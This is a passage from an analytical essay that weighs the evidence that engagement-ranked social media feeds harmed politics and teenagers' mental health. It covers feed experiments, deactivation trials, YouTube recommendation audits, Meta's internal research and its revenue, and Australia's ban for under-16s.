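The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users, whose feeds were altered for the last seven days. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder when they answered questions inside the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change, so they were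 probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is good evidence that hostile posts make people feel colder toward their political opponents. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because everyone's feed in the experiment used it. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is right, a ranking that rewards engagement would increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, however, the political posts that the ranking picked were themselves more hostile than those in the chronological feed. The two results partly conflict, but the platform had changed a good deal between the studies.

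Stray and colleagues tested whether less divisive rankings still have an effect after months of use. Their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal rankings or got one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the five had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 standard deviations), and the other added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum (0.044). The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey, and the extension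 worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

The choice of units can make these effects sound large or trivial. A change of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of the national trend. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither implies that feeds caused the national trend.

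The alternative rankings had little effect on usage. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. This complicates the skeptics' account, because if a less divisive ranking reduces activity so little, the pursuit of engagement can't fully explain why platforms haven't adopted one. Users did report slightly worse experiences, though, mainly with the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

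### Switching the ranking on

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed, who made up about a quarter of participants. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and 4,965 people finished.

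Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved users' opinions about policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions, and neither switch had any detectable effect on affective polarization.

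The accounts people follow may explain why turning the ranking on had an effect but turning it off did not. People who were new to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. In chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the ranking off keeps following the accounts it introduced. The Meta experiments may have found no effect partly because their participants had spent years building up lists of friends and pages with the ranking's help.

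There are other possible explanations. The comparison for switching the ranking on involved only about 1,200 people, all of whom had deliberately chosen the chronological feed. They were somewhat older and better educated than other users. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but unmeasured personality traits may also have made these people react differently. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. It also shows persuasion rather than polarization, since people can move to the right without disliking their opponents more. Its direction may depend on what X's owner wants the ranking to promote, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

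| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | More than 20,000 per platform, three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off, 2023 | 4,965, seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1,256, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder toward opponents |
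| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386, up to six months | 0.027 standard deviations lower |

The results on affective polarization conflict less than the headlines about them suggested. Swapping a platform's whole ranking for a chronological feed, or the reverse, did not change how people felt about their political opponents. Deliberately changing the amount of hostile or constructive content changed those feelings slightly. The results conflict more on political opinions, which X's ranking changed and Facebook's apparently did not. Either the platform or the period could explain this difference, because X is more political than most platforms and Facebook was under emergency rules in late 2020. The most direct way to find out would be to switch Facebook users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, as the X experiment did, but nobody has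 done this yet.

### Who sees false and extreme content?

A review by Budak and colleagues concluded that exposure to false and extremist content is low on average and concentrated among a small minority, many of whom already hold extreme views and look for such content. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. Figures for total reach can make exposure seem higher than it is. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls may have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds.

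Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, have since measured how often all active American adults on both platforms saw posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. These posts made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. For three months around the election, the team also removed them from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Removing them did not measurably change belief in false claims, polarization, trust in the media or the other outcomes the team studied, even among the heaviest consumers of these sources, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

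Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies how misinformation spreads, thinks people will read too much into the study. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Rizoiu objects that it could count only sources that fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. By one estimate, misleading posts about Covid vaccines that nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers had. The experiment also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, at a time when the emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in everyone's feed. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so exposure there may now be higher.

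In the 2020 data, 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. That minority is much broader than the 1% of Twitter users in 2016. For the most exposed 2.5%, or nearly six million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The average of 1.1% is reassuring about the typical user but is a poor guide to what these people saw. Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

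It is harder to establish whether these people sought the content out than whether they saw it. Budak and colleagues note that when Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. Many viewers of extremist YouTube channels subscribe to them or arrive through links from elsewhere, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. This suggests demand, although Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking influences which accounts people choose to follow, so a subscription may itself have begun with a recommendation. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback makes it hard to separate what audiences want from what algorithms do.

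Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Exposure may be much higher elsewhere, especially in countries without reliable news outlets. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

A popular explanation of radicalization is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step toward more extreme videos. This is hard to test because a person's viewing history reflects both what they wanted to watch and what YouTube recommended. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by using bots that imitated real users.

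They drew on the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and chose 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about the tastes of all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

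preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the suggested videos

On average, people watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for them. This held for all three ways of following suggestions, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

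Earlier audits had found that users who blindly follow YouTube's recommendations get ideologically biased ones. Both findings can be correct, because YouTube might offer a far-right viewer many far-right videos, yet fewer than that viewer would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that measuring what the recommender adds requires a comparison with what the person would otherwise have watched.

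The comparison also has weaknesses. A person who always clicks on the most extreme of 30 suggestions may reach more extreme videos than a bot that picks one at random. The real viewers had also been getting YouTube recommendations all along, so the formula's estimate of their preferences may include tastes that the recommender helped form.

The study also covers only the period after YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, so critics of the earlier system may have been right. Budak and colleagues say that YouTube made those changes in response to outside criticism. If so, public pressure may partly explain the mild results since then, and those results can't show that a recommender optimized only for engagement would be harmless.

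### What trials on individuals cannot detect

Like Facebook's own tests of its 2018 change, all the randomized experiments above miss any effect that reaches both groups of users. A simple equation shows how much they could be missing:

*P* = *P*₀ + *aR* + *bS*

Here *P* is a person's level of polarization and *P*₀ is what it would be without any engagement ranking. *R* is 1 if that person's feed is ranked for engagement and 0 if it isn't. *S* is the share of all users whose feeds are ranked that way. *a* is the effect of a person's own feed, and *b* is the effect of everybody's feeds on the society the person lives in.

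A trial that compares people whose feeds are ranked by engagement with people whose feeds are not measures only *a*, the effect of ranking a person's own feed. It misses *b*, the effect of ranking everyone else's feeds, because both groups are equally exposed to that effect and it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Ranking everyone's feed changes each user's polarization by *a* + *b*. If, for illustration, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.20, even a flawless trial would give an answer of 0.03 when the true effect is 0.23, and adding participants would not correct the error. For someone who never opens the app, *b* is the entire effect, which makes it an externality.

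Several mechanisms could make *b* large. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which content spreads, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If politicians attack each other more as a result, even people without accounts will hear the attacks on television. Budak and colleagues, who are generally doubtful about large effects, accept that social media could in theory push news producers toward sensational or highly partisan coverage. Effects could also pass between friends. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which people who became less polarized went on to like and share posts that were less polarizing.

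For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform that adopted their rankings for everyone would reduce polarization more than their trial did. This seems a reasonable guess, but their experiment could not test it. The direct evidence for *b* is thin and consists largely of self-interested accounts like those the Polish and Spanish parties gave Facebook.

Studies that pay people to quit a platform can't measure its effect on society as a whole, because everyone else stays on it. Their results are also mixed. Budak and colleagues report that Americans who gave up Facebook became less polarized on issues but disliked their opponents just as much, while people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who gave it up came to view other groups less favorably. A better test would change the ranking in some regions and not in others, but only the platforms could run it, and national politicians and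 media would still reach both sets of regions. Budak and colleagues think questions about the total effect of social media on society are probably unanswerable, as they are for television.

### How much of the charge stands?

Experiments have shown that ranking changes what people see, and that hostile political posts make people feel slightly colder toward their political opponents. Researchers still disagree about whether platforms' actual rankings have changed political opinions, and about the extent to which the heaviest consumers of misinformation found it on their own. No one has tested the effect on whole societies.

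Skeptics who need a proven harm to weigh against the platforms' profits will therefore struggle to find one in politics. But if *b* is large, customers are also badly placed to punish that harm. A user who quit the platform would still have the same politicians, newspapers and neighbors, and could not tell how much of their hostility came from the feed.

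## Did social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Skeptics have a better chance of proving that social media harms teenagers' mental health than that it harms politics, because much of the harm to mental health would fall on users themselves and researchers can test for it by having people stop using the product. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether social media is safe for the teenagers who use it today, and whether its spread caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety in the 2010s. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* made him the best-known critic of these platforms, thinks they are unsafe and probably caused much of the rise.

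### A rise with many possible causes

Young people's mental health got worse as social media spread. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data.

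Timing alone can't show that social media was the cause. Smartphones and fast internet spread in the same years, and young people may also have become more willing to say in surveys that they felt depressed. Meta uses timing in its own defense, pointing out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, while social media use rose or held steady. This is evidence against the claim that more use always means more depression, but 2021 was a pandemic year, so part of the fall may be a recovery from covid.

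### Comparing heavy and light users

Teenagers who use social media heavily are more depressed than those who use it lightly. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. For girls the ratio was 2.65, slightly higher than for sleeping under seven hours a night (2.45) and much higher than for poverty (1.22).

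Studies that average over all users find much weaker links. Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and general well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure mixes depression with things like social connection. They point out that the same analysis found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Even a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the differences in depression between people. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson and colleagues pooled 46 studies and found no clinically relevant link between time on social media and young people's mental health, according to Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*.

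The link could also run the other way, with depression leading teenagers to scroll more. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and one of Haidt's main critics, argued in Nature that studies that follow people over time suggest that young people who already have problems use the platforms more often or in different ways. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited don't support this claim, and that in several recent studies heavier use came before depression. They accept that some studies find influence in both directions.

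*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Melbourne students with yearly surveys. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. But another factor, such as trouble at home, could still have caused both the heavier use and the depressive symptoms.

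All these studies also deserve limited weight because the standard non-experimental methods can be unreliable. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) applied those methods to data from its own experiment, which had already produced a better estimate. The methods' results were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes made a harm look like a benefit or the reverse.

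### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which allows a cleaner comparison. Braghieri and colleagues combined its opening dates at 775 colleges with a large national survey of students' health, and calculated:

effect of Facebook = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting for it

The subtraction removes anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. It also removes lasting differences between colleges, because it compares only changes. The method assumes that mental health would otherwise have changed in the same way at both groups of colleges, as it had in the semesters before Facebook arrived.

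Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. By one estimate, this equals a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Facebook could account for roughly 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, but this is a rough guess at best because it assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years while the site changed a great deal.

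Unfavorable comparison with other students seems to have caused much of the harm. The harm was larger for students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank.

Researchers have run similar comparisons on the arrival of fast internet. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health got worse afterwards, especially among young women. They also found one American study in which mental health improved, which the study attributed to a stronger local economy. These studies include teenagers, but they measure the effect of everything people do online.

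### Paying people to log off

Randomized experiments give the strongest evidence of causation. The largest was part of the 2020 collaboration between Meta and outside academics that also tested chronological feeds. Allcott and colleagues offered some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the US election, and a control group $25 to stay off for only the first week. About 31,000 people then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

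Quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The average change was about what you would see if 4 in every 100 people went from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness have an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

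The effect of quitting Instagram was larger among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111. This fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and unplanned comparisons produce more false positives. The experiment also had no participants under 18.

Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, mostly find larger effects. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 trials in which people cut down or quit. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten that measured depression. The most recent, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), covers 35 studies, most of them lasting one to three weeks. Ferguson's own meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a smaller average effect, which was not clearly different from zero.

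The last column of the table shows how far each effect would move a typical person in a line of 100 people ordered by mental health.

| Evidence | People studied | Effect (standard deviations) | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrives (Braghieri and colleagues) | College students | 0.085 worse | 3.4 |
| Quitting Facebook (Allcott and colleagues) | Adults | 0.060 better | 2.4 |
| Quitting Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | Adults | 0.041 better | 1.6 |
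| 27 experiments (Ferguson) | Mixed | 0.088 better, not significant | 3.5 |
| 32 trials (Burnell and colleagues) | Students and other adults | 0.17 better | 6.7 |
| 35 studies, depression only (*Effect of Social Media Constraints*) | Mostly college age | 0.22 better | 8.7 |
| 10 trials, depression only (May and colleagues) | Volunteers in trials | 0.25 better | 9.9 |

The smaller trials probably overstate the benefit of quitting, because participants know whether they have quit, and those who expect to feel better without Instagram may report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the control group quit for a week too, and they found some of the smallest effects. Their experiment may understate the benefit, since it measured only the effect of staying off for five more weeks than the control group.

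The length of the break may explain some of Ferguson's result. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that Ferguson had not examined it. Haidt and Rausch report that when researchers split the same experiments by length, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (by 0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156). A short break might bring on something like withdrawal. But Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by length in their larger set of trials.

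Age is the larger gap in this evidence. Everyone in Burnell's 32 trials was a college student or other adult, and the average age was 23. Haidt and Rausch use these trials to argue that cutting back improves *adolescents'* mental health. Burnell and colleagues say that even for the people studied, the effects were small and gave "only weak support" for restricting use. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a trial that will randomize whole groups of young friends, notes that relatively few earlier trials included anyone under 18.

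### Meta's own research

Meta ran its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. The study became public in November 2025 through a filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to Meta documents quoted in the filing and described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

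The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

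Meta's objection has some merit, since people who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may well expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have run a better study if it wanted the answer. That same year it took part in one, the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which used Meta's data and staff under an agreement that Meta could not block publication. The two studies' results point in the same direction, so Project Mercury adds little to the evidence that Facebook does harm. Outsiders also could not check its methods, because the underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared. Project Mercury matters more as evidence of what Meta knew, because the filing alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

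Haidt and Rausch describe another internal study, which surveyed teenagers in six countries. A third of the girls thought Instagram had worsened their problems with body image, and 22% thought it had helped. In a separate Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. The girls could be wrong about what affected their body image, but an unwanted sexual advance is a harm in itself, even if it doesn't raise a teenager's depression score.

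### How a small average can hide a large harm

A small average effect can hide serious harm to some users. Suppose quitting social media would help 10% of users by a full standard deviation, make another 20% worse off by 0.2 because they lose touch with friends, and do nothing for everyone else. The average benefit would be 0.10 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is what Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, and social media would be a serious public health problem. The average would be the same if everyone benefited by 0.06, but then the effect would hardly matter to anyone. *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* makes the same point about Ferguson's average of 0.088, which could combine real harms with real benefits.

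Studies that looked for a badly affected minority of users have had mixed results. In the 2020 experiment, quitting did not help heavier users significantly more than lighter ones, or unhappy people significantly more than happy ones. But the experiment compared the top half of users with the bottom half, which could easily miss a problem confined to one user in twenty. The 2026 meta-analysis found that cutting back reduced anxiety more in studies whose participants had started with heavier use.

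Small shifts can also matter when many people are close to a threshold. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the effect they take from the trials, would cut this share by roughly a third, to about 5.0%. With the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, the share would fall by about a tenth. Many of the people who moved above 41 would feel only slightly better, but a tenth of all depression would still be a great deal of suffering.

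Haidt and Rausch give two further reasons to think the trials understate the harm. They argue that puberty is a sensitive period, so a few weeks' break at 23 may reveal little about the effects of years of heavy use from age 11. They also argue that social media changed life for whole groups. Teenagers began spending less time together in person, which affected even those without accounts, and a teenager who quits alone may end up lonelier. Trials on individuals can't detect these group effects, for the same reason that they can't measure how ranked feeds change a whole country's politics.

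Facebook's arrival at colleges is a partial test of this second argument, because the survey covered everyone on campus, including the roughly 15% who never joined. If group effects were very large, the result should have been much worse than in experiments where individuals quit, but it was similar. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 on severe depression, compared with 0.09 on feeling depressed in an earlier deactivation experiment. They caution that the studies differed in many ways, and a few semesters of early Facebook may not resemble a childhood spent on Instagram.

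Critics accept that some teenagers suffer. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks that a small number of people use social media so compulsively that it seriously impairs their lives, but that "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority. Haidt and Rausch estimate that about 10% of American adolescents, or just under four million, have this kind of problem with at least one platform. So the two sides disagree mainly about how large the vulnerable minority is and whether to restrict everyone to protect it. Most teenagers also report benefits. In a Pew survey, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported.

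### What has Australia's ban shown so far?

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law could eventually provide evidence that the trials lack, because it applies to young teenagers and to whole groups of friends at once. So far it has changed behavior too little for researchers to learn much about its effect on mental health.

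Three months after Australia's social media ban for under-16s began, more than eight in ten children were still using social media, and most used it as often as before, according to a study by the country's internet regulator (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). The regulator blamed the companies for failing to carry out effective age checks. The share of children with accounts did fall, from 52% to 42% (Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots, so they don't seem to have moved from feeds to assistants.

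University of Newcastle researchers found similar results when they surveyed 408 teenagers before the ban and three months after it. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, and 15 to 19% of the teenagers used fake accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

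If one child in ten had stopped using social media completely and each gained 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.02, far too little to detect among 408 people. A flat depression rate in Australia this year would therefore be weak evidence that social media is harmless. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age at which children start, along with parents and schools, may be just as important as restricting access.

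### Was engagement ranking responsible?

Social media is a precedent for AI only if companies did harm by tuning their products for engagement. Evidence that social media in general is bad for teenagers doesn't establish this, because any service that lets people compare their lives might do some of the same harm.

Facebook's arrival at colleges is the clearest example of the problem. Allcott and colleagues point out that the site had no news feed in 2004 and 2005, so engagement ranking could not have caused any harm in those years. Braghieri and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the site worsened students' mental health by disrupting their lives, which is the kind of harm one would expect from a product built to hold attention. They warn that their estimates can't measure the effects of features Facebook added later.

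Deactivation experiments have a different weakness: they remove friends' photos, strangers' messages, ranking and notifications all at once. Also, people who quit Instagram in 2020 spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. Many of those apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, also compete for attention. The experiments therefore partly compare one engagement-ranked feed with another, and could find almost no effect even if all such feeds did equal harm.

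Changing only the ranking is a better test, but the results described earlier are mixed and not specifically about teenagers. Facebook's 2018 change made no measurable difference to well-being, while the posts Twitter's ranking picked left readers sadder and more anxious, at least in the moment.

Lost sleep is the most plausible route from engagement tuning to teenagers' distress. Lauren Hale, a sleep researcher at Stony Brook University, and two colleagues found that young people fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less on nights when they used their phones more than usual. Comparing each person with their own average rules out the possibility that poor sleepers simply own more distracting phones, but teenagers may also use their phones more because they can't sleep. In separate work on teenagers' app use, published in November 2026, the same team estimated that the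 limits Meta had accepted in a legal settlement would block an average of 25 late-night notifications and 37 during school hours if all five major platforms adopted them, according to Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*.

Company documents suggest that some employees saw the connection. In court records that Haidt and Rausch quote, an internal Meta email gives the overall goal as "total teen time spent". A senior data scientist at the company worried that rewarding teams for more sessions would make the product more addictive "without providing much more value". The potato-chip model describes this problem, in which a feed becomes harder to leave without becoming more worthwhile. A TikTok executive said that children watch because the algorithm is so good, and listed sleeping and eating among the things it might keep them from.

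These remarks show that companies pursued teenagers' time while some staff doubted that spending it on the apps was good for them, though the remarks don't measure harm. The pursuit of their time matters even if the underlying harm comes from comparison rather than ranking, because a girl who feels worse after seeing her classmates' photos will probably feel worse still if the app brings her back to them five times a night. It is uncertain how much worse, since the largest experiment found no clear sign that quitting helped heavy users more than others.

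## Why did users and advertisers not punish the harm?

The skeptics' third premise is that users and advertisers kept rewarding the platforms. Meta is the easiest company to check because it publishes quarterly revenue and because leaks and lawsuits have exposed much of its internal research.

### Meta's record since 2018

Meta's revenue was $55.8 billion in 2018, the year Facebook rebuilt its feed around comments and shares. By 2025 its annual revenue had reached $201 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

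| Period | What happened | Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook adopts "meaningful social interactions" | $55.8 billion |
| 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes internal research on Instagram and teenage girls | $117.9 billion |
| 2023 | Dozens of US states sue over harm to children | $134.9 billion |
| 2025 | A court filing describes Project Mercury | $201 billion |
| January–March 2026 | A verdict finds Meta and Google liable for addictive design | $56.3 billion, up 33% on a year earlier |
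| July–September 2026 | Meta settles with most states | $64.6 billion, up 26% |

The number of people using at least one of Meta's apps each day rose from a little over 2 billion in late 2018 to 3.64 billion in the latest figure from *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That count is weaker evidence than the revenue because it includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people mainly use to send messages.

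Nobody knows how fast Meta would have grown without the scandals. Its annual revenue fell only once in this period, by about 1% in 2022, the year after the leaks. Meta blamed a weak advertising market, competition from TikTok and Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users, which it expected to cost the company about $10 billion that year. These explanations are more plausible than delayed outrage over the leaks, since growth resumed in 2023 while the lawsuits multiplied.

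### What advertisers reacted to

In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers tried to punish Facebook by joining Stop Hate for Profit, an advertising boycott over hate speech. Facebook's revenue for July to September still rose 22% from a year earlier. This was a weak test of what a longer boycott could do, because the pandemic was pushing shopping online and many companies had joined for only a month. But Facebook also had millions of small advertisers, and it sells ad space by auction, so when a big brand withdraws, its competitors can buy the same space a little more cheaply.

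Twitter's advertisers reacted more strongly after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues note in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that Twitter's average price per thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then recovered to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as anecdotal evidence that advertisers respond weakly to toxic content. Prices alone probably understate the response, because they don't show how many ads Twitter sold. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had dropped by about half.

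Advertisers can hurt a platform, but they were mainly protecting their brands, which gives them little reason to object to most of the harms described so far. A shampoo company may be embarrassed if its ad appears beside a racist post, but if a 14-year-old sees the ad at one in the morning, the company still gets the view it paid for. Advertisers may not even notice the embarrassing cases, since research cited in the same paper found that they were unaware of misinformation near their ads. In 2025, Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more for each.

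### Users who wanted to use less

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) measures how much social media use comes from failures of self-control, a kind of internality. In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could use the app to set themselves daily limits that took effect the next day. A person with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit, but 89% of those who had the feature used it, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

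Other participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group. One would expect this if use is partly a habit, so that an hour today makes another hour tomorrow more likely.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. In their original paper, they also found that people were partly unaware of these problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. The potato-chip model relies on a similar assumption.

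If ads increase in proportion to minutes, these people saw almost a third of their ads during time they would have preferred, in advance, to spend on something else. A platform that helped users keep to their own plans would lose the revenue from those ads. The people who overuse a feed the most are therefore its most valuable users, at least as measured by ads.

The researchers measured the 16% directly but estimated the 31% with the model. They also guided participants through setting limits, and think the feature would have had a smaller effect without that guidance. The effect of self-control problems varied widely around the average, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, so weak self-control can't be the only reason people stayed.

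### The cost of leaving alone

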